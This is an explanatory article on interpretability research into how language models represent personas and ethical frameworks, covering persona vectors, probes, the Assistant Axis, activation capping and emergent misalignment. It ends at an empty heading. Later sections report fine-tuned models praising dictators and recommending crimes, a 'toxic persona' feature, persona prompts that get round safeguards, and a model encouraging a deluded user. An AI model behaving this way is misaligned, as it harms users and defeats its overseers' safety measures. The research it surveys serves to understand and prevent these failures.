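# Internal representations of personas and ethical frameworks in language models

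## Personas, ethical frameworks and directions in a model's activations

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. The same model can answer a moral question as a Kantian, a utilitarian, a priest or a cynic, depending on the words that come before the question. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a model computes while producing its output, and look for what changes in them when the model switches between these voices. They have found patterns associated with characters, with ethical theories and with kinds of moral concern such as care or loyalty. Researchers still disagree about how these patterns relate to each other. Each moral voice might have its own internal representation, the model might have a single moral representation that it expresses in different styles depending on the prompt, or the answer might be something in between.

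One example is an old dilemma in which a murderer comes to a man's door and asks whether the friend he has hidden is inside. Immanuel Kant (1797), in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*, argues that if the man cannot avoid answering yes or no, he must tell the truth. Kant concedes that a lie would not wrong the murderer, but argues that it would wrong people in general, because every lie helps to destroy trust in declarations and the force of contracts. He adds that if the man says the friend is out, and the friend has in fact slipped out unseen, the murderer may meet him in the street and kill him, and the liar would then be responsible for the death.

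John Stuart Mill reaches the opposite conclusion. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1861), he too treats truthfulness as close to sacred, since social life depends on people trusting each other's word. But he bases the rule on its usefulness, so he allows exceptions. The main one lets a person keep information from a wrongdoer when only a denial would save someone from great and undeserved harm.

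Both men worry about the decay of trust, and they disagree only about whether the rule allows exceptions. A model's computation should therefore be largely the same when it writes the Kantian answer as when it writes the utilitarian one, with a small difference accounting for the opposite verdicts. What counts as "the Kantian answer" is also unclear. *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* (Timmermann, 2025) reports that interpreters think little of Kant's essay and call it "grotesque" or "morally perverse". A model learns from the interpreters as well as from Kant, so its Kantian answer may well permit the lie.

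### Activations, directions and how to find them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The residual stream is the running activation that each layer takes as input and adds its result to, so later layers can still use what an earlier one added. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probes OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers.

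An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a line through that space along which some property of the text, or of the model's behaviour, varies. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, one multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The same sum, for two directions of length 1, gives their cosine similarity: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they stand at right angles, −1 if they are opposite. Random directions in so large a space nearly always stand close to right angles. In 2,048 dimensions their cosines scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.2, which looks like nothing, is far outside chance. (Real activations crowd into fewer dimensions than that, which makes a matched control a better yardstick than random vectors.)

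The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. A researcher runs the model on texts that show some property and on texts that lack it, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. This method produces persona vectors, which are directions for character traits.

A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* (Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, 2026) uses logistic regression, which computes w·h + b for an activation h and converts the result into a probability. The learned weights w define a direction, but that direction may be unreliable even if the probe classifies well. Each of Reblitz-Richardson's probes has 2,049 parameters but only 64 training sentences, so many different directions separate the examples perfectly. To test stability, Reblitz-Richardson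 resampled the training pairs 200 times, retrained the probe each time, and counted the original direction as stable if its mean cosine similarity with the retrained directions was above 0.8.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labelled examples. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of numbers z, and a decoder rebuilds h as a sum of feature directions weighted by the entries of z (notation from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety). Training pushes most of those entries to zero for any given text. Researchers hope that each of the few remaining features then has one meaning that a person can recognise. Because nobody chooses the features in advance, a researcher who wants one for "duty" has to search for it, and may find several or none.

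Unlike these methods, which only read the model's activations, steering changes them. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where v is a vector and α sets its strength, and the later layers use the altered activation.

### What a probe shows and what takes an intervention

When a probe works, the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it.

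Xu and colleagues trained probes on six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, using the ETHICS benchmark, a collection of short moral scenarios in five parts: deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and commonsense. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on utilitarianism. Steering the model along the directions the probes had learned shifted its preference between the options labelled A and B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate. The probes' predictions were also unreliable when the team reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, so the probes had at least partly learned the benchmark's phrasing. The 95% accuracy alone is therefore not strong evidence of an ethical representation.

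Steering also has limits. If adding a vector changes the output as expected, the later layers do respond to that vector. But a strong enough vector can move activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, and the response there may have little to do with how the model normally works. A natural companion test is to remove the direction and check what the model can no longer do. The measure of success also has to be narrow, because a vector that makes any text more moralistic will raise both a "Kantian" score and a "utilitarian" one.

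### Personas, frameworks, foundations and traditions

A persona is a character that the model's text expresses, and the default Assistant is one of them. An ethical framework is a theory of what makes acts right. Deontology bases rightness on duties and rules, utilitarianism on total welfare, and virtue ethics on moral character. The same persona, such as a gruff sailor, can reason from duty in one answer and from consequences in another. But a prompt such as "answer as Immanuel Kant" changes the character, the period vocabulary and the theory at once, so a vector computed from the resulting difference in activations mixes all three.

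Moral Foundations Theory, which comes from psychology, lists kinds of concern that people respond to (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in some versions, liberty) and sorts them into an individualising and a binding group. A foundation does not determine what someone should do. If a murderer comes to a man's door looking for his friend, care and loyalty are reasons to lie whatever ethical theory the man holds, and the theory determines how much those reasons should count. Researchers use these terms carelessly. Reblitz-Richardson calls a foundation a "framework", and warns in a footnote that the word does not refer there to a position like deontology. The paper's results are therefore only indirectly relevant to the theories of Kant and Mill.

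A tradition is larger still, and the best-known account of one is Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). MacIntyre imagines that rioters destroy the natural sciences and that later generations try to rebuild them from charred pages and half-remembered theories. These people use the old scientific words but argue endlessly, with no agreed way to settle disputes. His thesis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* recounts, is that in the actual world "the language of morality is in the same state of grave disorder". He thinks modern people argue with fragments of older moral systems but no longer share the ways of life in which those systems made sense. In the American abortion debate, for example, each side reasons validly from its premises, but neither can give the other a reason to accept them. Many philosophers reply that such disputes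 are unresolvable by nature, so their persistence doesn't show that anything was lost.

If MacIntyre is right about moral language, a model's training text contains several moral vocabularies, each with its own premises, and the model will predict the next word better if it can tell them apart. That is a reason to expect several voices. It is a weaker reason to expect several structures behind them, because MacIntyre also thinks that modern speakers choose whichever vocabulary suits them and use it for one purpose, to express their preferences and persuade others. (He holds that emotivism, the view that moral judgments only express preferences, is false about what moral words mean but accurate about how people now use them.) A model could imitate such speakers with a single scale from approval to disapproval and several styles of expression.

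MacIntyre also explains why a tradition is more than its vocabulary. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* describes his idea of a practice as a complex social activity, like chess or medicine, that offers goods people can get only by taking part. Newcomers must accept a practice's standards before they can help revise them. A tradition carries practices across generations, along with its texts and a continuing argument about how to improve them, and it shapes what its members count as a good reason. By this standard, a vector that makes the word "duty" more likely has captured some Kantian vocabulary. To claim that it captures more than vocabulary, a researcher would have to show that it also makes the model accept and reject arguments as a Kantian would.

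### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Under the separate structures hypothesis, each moral voice has its own internal representation, and the prompt selects one. Under the single moral axis hypothesis, all moral judgment runs along one line from acceptable to unacceptable, and the voices differ only in style. Under the shared subspace hypothesis, the voices have distinguishable directions, but these all lie in one small region that causes the model's moral judgments.

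| Hypothesis | Cosine between two voices' directions | A probe trained on one voice and tested on another | Swapping one voice's steering vector for another's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate structures | near 0 | near chance | the answer switches to the other framework |
| Single moral axis | near 1 | works about equally well everywhere | changes nothing that matters |
| Shared subspace | in between, closer for some pairs | works partly, better for some pairs | keeps most of the effect, with a small difference left over |

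Reblitz-Richardson calls the cosine pattern isolation when the mean cosine goes to 0, collapse when it goes to 1, and integration when it stays between, with some pairs closer than others. These patterns do not exactly match the hypotheses. Reblitz-Richardson's probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so a collapse would mean that the model has one direction for "this text involves morality", which is different from having one direction for "this act is wrong". *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measures both kinds of direction in 14 models. The category direction raises the probability of moral words, while the stance direction raises the model's evaluation of whatever is under discussion. The two point partly against each other, with cosines from −0.01 to −0.47.

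The stance direction also complicates the idea of a single moral axis. Adding it raised evaluations in moral, normative and descriptive test pairs in all 14 models, typically by 70 to 150% of the gap between the two versions of a pair. If moral judgment does lie along one axis, that axis may be a general scale of good and bad that also applies to things with no moral content.

Writing style also affects the cosines. The value "near 1" applies to directions that separate acceptable from unacceptable acts *within* a voice. A vector built by subtracting neutral answers from Kantian ones also captures the style of Kant's prose, so its cosine with another framework's vector could be well below 1 even if the model represented acceptability along a single axis.

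Xu and colleagues rely on probe transfer, the second test in the table. Their deontology probes reached 67% accuracy on virtue scenarios, while their commonsense probes reached 51% on justice, where guessing gives about 50%. They conclude that this unevenness rules out a single good-or-bad dimension, which seems too strong. Each part of the benchmark has its own template, and the rewording test showed that the probes depend on phrasing. Probes that had also learned the five templates could produce the same uneven results even if the model had a single moral dimension. Xu and colleagues argue that surface cues would transfer uniformly, but that holds only for cues that all five parts share.

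An exchange test is less likely to mislead because it measures the vectors' effects. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applies this idea to Kantian and utilitarian vectors in a competing-target test. If a Kantian vector pushes answers towards Kantian ethics no more than a utilitarian vector does, it is not Kantian in any useful sense, even if it separates Kantian from utilitarian text well.

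### Shared and specific components

Papers in this field often report that a "shared component" accounts for a large part of a set of vectors. Such figures are simple to calculate but can be misleading.

Take n vectors of length 1 whose cosines, averaged over all pairs, equal c. Write each vector as the mean of the whole set plus its own remainder. The mean is the shared component and the remainder is the specific one. The remainders add up to zero, so the cross terms cancel, and on average over the set the squared length of the mean and the squared length of the remainder add up to 1. The squared length of the mean is the sum of all n² products between vectors, divided by n². Of these products, n pair a vector with itself and equal 1, and the other n(n − 1) average c. This gives

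shared part = (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

and the specific part is whatever is left. Two vectors with c = 0.8 are therefore 90% shared and 10% specific.

Even for unrelated vectors (c = 0), the formula gives 1/n, which is 50% for two vectors, about 17% for six and about 6% for sixteen. Every figure of this kind therefore needs its baseline beside it, and "90% shared" for a pair has to be compared with 50%. Reblitz-Richardson's six foundation directions have a mean cosine of 0.26, which makes them 38% shared. Six non-moral concepts with a mean cosine of 0.013, the value for the paper's control set, would be 18% shared, just above the baseline. Rescaling the shared part so that the baseline counts as 0 and identical vectors as 1 gives c, so the mean cosine is better for comparing sets of different sizes.

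The way the vectors are built can raise the floor further. Suppose a researcher makes a Kantian and a utilitarian vector by subtracting the same batch of neutral answers from the Kantian answers and from the utilitarian answers. Both vectors then contain the subtracted batch. If the Kantian, utilitarian and neutral answers each differ from the model's average by the same amount, in unrelated directions, the two vectors will have a cosine of 0.5 and count as 75% shared, even though they have nothing moral in common. Reblitz-Richardson avoids this problem by giving each moral sentence its own matched neutral sentence, and by building the non-moral control the same way.

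A component's share of squared length also doesn't measure its share of influence. In the 90/10 case, the specific component is about a third as long as the shared one (the square roots are 0.32 and 0.95), which is far from negligible. Most of what Kant and Mill wrote about lying would also be in the shared component, but whether to lie to save the friend's life depends on the specific one.

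## Mapping characters as directions

Researchers have mapped characters more thoroughly than ethical theories, partly because characters are easier to prompt and to check. A model told to be rude will usually be rude, and any reader can tell. Most of this work builds on *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), which automated the difference-of-means method so that it needs only a description of a trait. The paper covers traits including evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) and hallucination (making up facts), and models including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

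### From a description to a vector

A strong language model first reads the trait description and writes the materials. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses the procedure for personality traits and lists those materials: five pairs of opposed system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation begins), forty questions likely to bring out the trait, and a guide for scoring the answers. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example pair for impoliteness. One prompt instructs the model to be impolite or harsh and not to soften its language, and the other instructs it to stay polite and respectful even when it expresses its true opinion.

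The model under study answers half of the questions under both kinds of prompt, and the researchers keep the other half for testing. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, because models don't always do what the prompt asks. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) discards answers that don't show the intended trait or don't make sense. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which builds a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, keeps a pair of answers only if the altruistic one scores at least 50 and the other below 50.

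The researchers average the residual stream over all the tokens in each remaining answer. They then take the mean for the answers that show the trait and subtract the mean for those that suppress it, which gives the trait's vector, v. They compute v at every layer and keep the one that steers best, which tends to come from the middle or later layers. The altruism work uses layer 20 of 28.

Because v is computed from whole answers, it includes everything that differs between the two sets. One test question is about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. In the evil answer that Moskvoretskii and colleagues print, the speaker advises keeping the cash and returning the empty wallet, and adds that the neighbours should have been more careful with their money. The difference between the sets therefore includes both the wrong advice and the contemptuous tone.

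Directions can also be found without opposed prompts. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) starts from characters who already have personality scores, averages the activations of all characters with the same score, and fits a linear regression that predicts the score from the activation. The regression weights are the direction. This method uses the whole range of a trait, while the difference of means uses only the two ends.

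Once researchers have a trait vector, they can track the trait by taking the dot product of each new activation with the vector. Chen and colleagues used this method to detect character changes caused by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Fine-tuning can unintentionally move a model along a trait direction, as in emergent misalignment, where training on one kind of harmful example makes a model misbehave broadly. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to filter training data, and proposed preventative steering, which means steering the model during training so that it doesn't acquire the trait.

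### Which traits respond to steering

Feng and colleagues built vectors for both poles of each Big Five trait. The Big Five, the standard model of personality in psychology, consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The table gives the judge's average scores for four of their ten vectors at different steering strengths α.

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
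|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Compassionate | 71.8 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The two lower rows are the poles of agreeableness, and they come closest to a moral contrast. Steering hardly makes the model more compassionate, because the model already scores above 90, and it hardly makes the model selfish either. Feng and colleagues attribute the second failure to safety training, which is plausible. But a model that resists steering toward selfishness may also have given only mildly selfish examples when the researchers asked for selfish ones, and a vector built from such examples would be weak for that reason alone.

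Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) report an extreme case of this in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*. When the system prompt contained the word "evil", gpt-oss-20b refused to write any evil answers, so there were none to average. They tested 53 traits on that model and on Qwen3-8B, and sorted them into three groups. A trait is natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains at most 10 points from it. It is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points. It is intractable if it starts low and stays low under steering, or if the model won't produce examples of it.

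In both models, "ethical" is a natural trait, as is every other trait on the list for agents, such as resourceful and goal-oriented. The traits that moved most were exaggerated or unwelcome ones, such as hyperbole in both models, impoliteness in Qwen3-8B and sycophancy in gpt-oss-20b. This is a problem for studying moral voices with the same method, because steering shows least about traits a model already has, and careful Kantian and utilitarian answers both resemble what an assistant writes anyway.

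Trait vectors take shape early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed four of them (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A model at that stage can only continue text, so they replaced the system prompt with a description of a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the same trait's vector at the end of pretraining, which is far above chance in so large a space but still leaves them pointing in quite different directions. Successful steering therefore doesn't identify a unique vector for a trait. Different ways of eliciting a trait also gave vectors that all worked but brought out different aspects of it.

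These results fit the persona selection model, the view that pretraining teaches a model many characters and later training selects one. They also mean researchers can study moral characters in base models, before safety training makes some of those characters hard to elicit.

### Adding and subtracting traits

If characters are made of traits, adding trait vectors together should produce a character. Whether this works depends partly on the angles between the vectors. If vectors a and b have length 1 and cosine c, adding αa + βb to an activation moves it β + αc along b. When c is 0, the two traits don't interfere. When c is −0.5 and both strengths are equal, each vector cancels half of the other's effect.

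Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal (close to right angles) and report that adding and subtracting them changes the model's traits as expected. They gave a steered model a standard personality questionnaire, rewritten as scenarios so that the judge could score its behaviour. Adding the outgoing and compassionate vectors raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the compassionate vector from the outgoing one kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. For most traits, scores rose almost linearly with α (correlations above 0.9). On PersonalityBench, an outside test, steering scored 9.60 and supervised fine-tuning scored 9.61.

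They then let the model set the strengths itself. Before each reply, it reads the conversation and picks a number from −2 to 2 for each trait, and the system adds up the corresponding vectors. In one test dialogue, a food truck owner is invited to join a local association while his queue grows and nothing is ready for the next day. The unsteered model replies courteously and mentions being busy, while the steered one sounds harassed, although the offer and the decision are the same in both replies.

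Feng and colleagues call their trait directions orthogonal, but their own measurements show that some are not. Opposite poles have strongly negative cosines, as expected, but nervous and careless have a positive one. Feng and colleagues suspect this is because anxious characters in the training text are often also clumsy or distracted. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites two less favourable results. Bhandari and colleagues found that Big Five steering directions depend on each other geometrically, and Frising and Balcells found that linear Big Five directions make good probes but weaker steering vectors.

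Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test of composition, covering all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B. They counted a pair as constructive if both traits still scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone. Of the 171 pairs, 64 met these criteria, 67 had one trait dominate the other, and 40 collapsed, with both traits falling by more than 20 points. All 40 collapses involved two steerable traits. A trait that the model shows by default never collapsed, though it sometimes suppressed its partner.

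However, Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at maximum strength. Two vectors of equal length at right angles move an activation about 1.4 times as far as one, and the study had no control with random vectors of the same length. Some of the collapses may therefore have happened simply because the activation was moved too far. Feng and colleagues tested a few sensible combinations, while Zeng and colleagues tested every combination at full strength, so results for moderate mixtures would probably fall between the two.

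The Jungian paper avoids the problem by computing one vector for the whole combination and then measuring how much of it the single-trait vectors explain. That seems the better design for moral voices too, because a strict and dutiful character might have features that adding the vectors for strictness and dutifulness would miss.

### A space of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues studied where a model's default character sits among the others it can play. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including editor, gamer, oracle, ghost and hive. They tested three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, the model answered the same 240 questions under each of five system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question was about how it views people who take credit for others' work.

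The judge separated answers that fully played the role from answers in which the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's traits. Each kind with at least ten answers got its own vector, so a model could have one vector for "fully robot" and another for "somewhat robot". This produced between 377 and 463 vectors per model. A role has no natural opposite, so these vectors are plain averages of activations from the middle layer. Lu and colleagues subtracted the mean over all roles, leaving how each role differs from the average role.

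They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. It took 4 such directions to account for 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The leading direction was nearly the same in all three models, with the roles' positions along it correlating above 0.92. In Llama, the ghost, hermit, wraith, leviathan and bard are at one end, and the interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at the other. The default Assistant is 3% of the range from the consultant's end, but it lies in the middle on the next nine directions. Asude Demir found the same ordering by running PCA on SAE features in a five-week course project.

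Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation for the default Assistant minus the average activation across all fully played roles. At the middle layer, this axis has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the leading PCA direction in every model they tested. They recommend this definition because the leading PCA direction in another model might capture a different contrast.

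Lu and colleagues also looked for the axis in base models. When the base version of Gemma read answers written by its instruction-tuned version, its first three PCA directions had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruction-tuned version. Part of that agreement must come from the shared text, a problem that a steering test avoids. They gave two base models openings such as "My job is to" and steered them towards the Assistant while they completed the sentence. The models wrote more about being therapists and consultants, and less about having a spiritual or religious purpose. Base models therefore already have something like the Assistant, and it resembles a helpful professional.

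Steering the other way, away from the Assistant, weakens the default character. Lu and colleagues tested this with 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models normally play while still saying they are an AI. Under moderate steering, Qwen invented human biographies, such as that of an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma more often took nonhuman names and identities, and Llama took human and nonhuman ones equally often. Stronger steering made the models' responses mystical and theatrical, as when Qwen, playing a debugger, said "I pray to the god of the code."

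### Drift and activation capping

A model can also leave its default character without steering. Lu and colleagues had three other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects, and measured how far each reply lay along the Assistant Axis. Replies about coding and writing stayed in the Assistant's range. Replies in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved well away from that range, whichever model played the user. Typical triggers were emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular author's voice.

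The regression suggests that "persona drift" is closer to a reaction to the latest user message than to the gradual slide its name implies. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply landed, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. Ordinary how-to questions brought a drifting model back. But the simulated users tended to escalate, so a model could still drift far over a long conversation.

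To prevent drift, Lu and colleagues limit how far an activation can move along the axis. They call this activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. If the activation's component along v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation doesn't change. Otherwise, the formula raises that component to τ. The best setting put τ at the 25th percentile of the components along v in a large sample of Assistant and role-played answers, close to the Assistant's average, and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

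Capping reduced harmful answers to prompts that use a persona to get round a model's safeguards. The paper reports a reduction of nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary of it gives roughly 50%. Capping did not lower scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. It also changed longer conversations. In one, a simulated user came to believe that they were awakening an AI, and Qwen encouraged them even after they mentioned that their family was worried. With the cap, Qwen gave measured answers to the same messages. When users were in emotional distress, the capped models suggested that they also turn to other people. All the users were simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier or reasoning model even when the paper appeared.

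### Where moral and religious characters fall

The 275 roles include a prophet, a zealot, an evangelist, a pilgrim, a hermit, an altruist, an angel and a demon. Lu and colleagues don't discuss a Kantian or utilitarian role, so the map provides no direct evidence about how models represent ethical theories. It does show how models sort moral characters when no one specifies which differences matter.

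Religious figures mostly lie far from the Assistant. The hermit and the pilgrim are at the far end of the axis, and the zealot is among the five roles least similar to the default Assistant in both Gemma and Llama. The prophet is among the five most extreme roles in Gemma, but the paper labels the same list as the instruction-tuned model in one place and the base model in another, so one of the labels must be wrong.

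Distance from the Assistant does not measure moral character, however. In one experiment, Qwen played a role while answering a harmless question and then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often Qwen complied, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But the angel and the demon are about equally far from the Assistant, and Qwen complied more often as the demon. The axis reflects the strange, lofty way both characters speak, but not the moral difference between them.

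The weaker PCA directions come closer to a moral contrast. Qwen's third direction has the caregiver, counsellor, empath, idealist and healer at one end and the hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler and robot at the other. Lu and colleagues tentatively label it empathetic versus blunt, which accounts for the robot better than helping versus harming would. Llama's third direction has the altruist, evangelist, idealist, survivor and blogger at one end and the robot and mathematician at the other, which looks more like a contrast in passion than in goodness. Gemma's third groups the philosopher with the archaeologist and the collector, as people who work alone. No moral axis appears in all three models, at least among the strongest directions, and nobody has steered along these weaker ones to check what they do.

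A parallel map of 240 traits shows the same mixture. In Qwen, "benevolent" and "forgiving" fall at the same end of one direction as "gregarious", while "callous" falls at the other end with "erudite" and "specialized". Lu and colleagues interpret this direction as running from accessible to erudite. The model's activations along it do reflect kindness, but combined with an approachable way of talking.

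### Shared axes and separate stores

The small number of directions counts against the separate structures hypothesis. The first four of the 448 components in Gemma's PCA were enough to reach 70% of the variation in its role vectors. If those vectors had equal lengths and unrelated directions, it would take over 300 components. Gemma's characters differ mostly in their positions on a few common scales.

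There are some reasons to discount this result. Many roles contribute two similar vectors, one for full and one for partial role-play, and averaging over 1,200 answers removes whatever a character does only on certain questions. The remaining 30% of the variation is also substantial. Two sober, analytical voices, such as a Kantian and a utilitarian, could have nearly the same scores on the main scales and differ only in that 30%.

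Persona vectors have a related weakness because a trait like evil combines moral content with a manner of speaking. Someone can courteously advise you to keep a wallet that isn't yours, or rudely tell you to give it back. To separate tone from advice, a researcher could collect four sets of answers, crossing good and bad advice with courteous and contemptuous tone, and subtract the good advice from the bad within each tone. The standard procedure uses only two sets, in which tone and advice tend to change together. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* found that persona-style vectors for rival ethical theories have the same effect as one another, but these vectors may also mix moral content with tone.

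Some evidence suggests that evil is more than rudeness. In the OLMo-3 experiments, rudeness fell at the stage where the model learns to imitate sample conversations, while evil and sycophancy fell only at the next stage, where it learns from people's preferences between answers. If an evil persona consisted only of a hostile tone, the training that reduced rudeness should have weakened it too. Harmful behavior can also fall while the role remains. When Lu and colleagues cap Qwen's activations, the model still takes on a shady role but redirects the user to legitimate options.

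Looking at the words a vector promotes would be a more direct check. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at a middle layer affects the final layer, averaged over many prompts. The method converts this estimate into a direction for each word in the vocabulary. Comparing a persona vector with those directions shows which words it makes the model more and less disposed to say. For the evil vector, insults at the top of the list would suggest manner, while words about deceiving or hurting people would suggest content, though a vector can promote these words without changing the model's advice.

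Two characters can share a direction but differ in what activates it. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction that tracks how much a model likes a task. In the default Assistant, this direction is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email, but in an evil persona it is strongly active for phishing. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that one direction separates claims the model treats as true from claims it treats as false, and that which claims it treats as true depends on the character it is playing.

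This suggests that voices could share a single moral axis and still differ in more than style. The characters in these experiments use one scale but put different things at the top of it. If ethical theories work the same way, a Kantian and a utilitarian voice could share a direction for "this act is wrong" and still disagree about lying to the murderer at the door. The cosine between their directions would be close to 1, so a researcher would have to check where each voice places the lie to see the disagreement.

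## Fine-tuning experiments on character and moral conduct

The mapping studies mostly leave a model's weights unchanged, while fine-tuning changes them and so allows a different test of how moral conduct is organised. Researchers can train a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, such as writing code with security holes, and then ask it about something unrelated, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. If the model has a separate rule for each area of life, only its code should get worse. If its conduct gets worse everywhere, at least part of that conduct depends on something general, which could be a character, a single scale of good and bad, or a habit of giving whichever answer the user would not want.

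### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a vulnerability. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), the team found that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions it had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance.

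The most informative control used the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course, and models trained on it showed little broad misalignment. Since the code was nearly identical, the difference must come from what the examples imply about the person writing it.

This control has not worked in every experiment. Nadaf repeated it on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, where 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. As expected, the first training step pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more when the code was not presented as educational, but this difference was absent from the model's answers by the end of training.

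The broad effect is easier to reproduce. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than exaggerated ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was about as vulnerable, so the effect does not depend on undoing safety training.

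Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information about how to behave than a full written answer does. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Wang and colleagues suggest that training may have drawn on a representation the model already had.

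### The toxic persona feature

To find that representation, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activation on 44 test questions rose after fine-tuning. They then took 1,000 features with large increases, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of the output incoherent.

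The strongest was feature 10, named "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. In ordinary text it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chat logs it is active on jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona. The increase in its activation after fine-tuning separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones in these experiments. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

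The other nine features make a single "evil switch" unlikely. Several of them respond to sarcasm, satire or deliberately terrible advice. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while a satire feature did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuning dataset also produced its own mixture of misconduct, and none matched the effect of any one feature. A sarcastic adviser has to know which advice is good in order to give the opposite, so a model in that role could be using its ordinary moral scale with the sign reversed.

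A little retraining eliminated almost all the misaligned answers. After 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of the answers were misaligned. (That makes 140 examples, although the paper reports 120.) After 35 steps on correct health advice, 0.5% were misaligned. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the original habit partly remained after the broader misalignment had mostly gone. This is what one would expect if fine-tuning had mainly changed which character the model plays and left the old character intact. However, some other kinds of misconduct had not returned to their original level even after 180 steps.

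In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature comparison in four open-weight models. Training on harmful examples strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text linked to those features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

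### Where different fine-tunes converge

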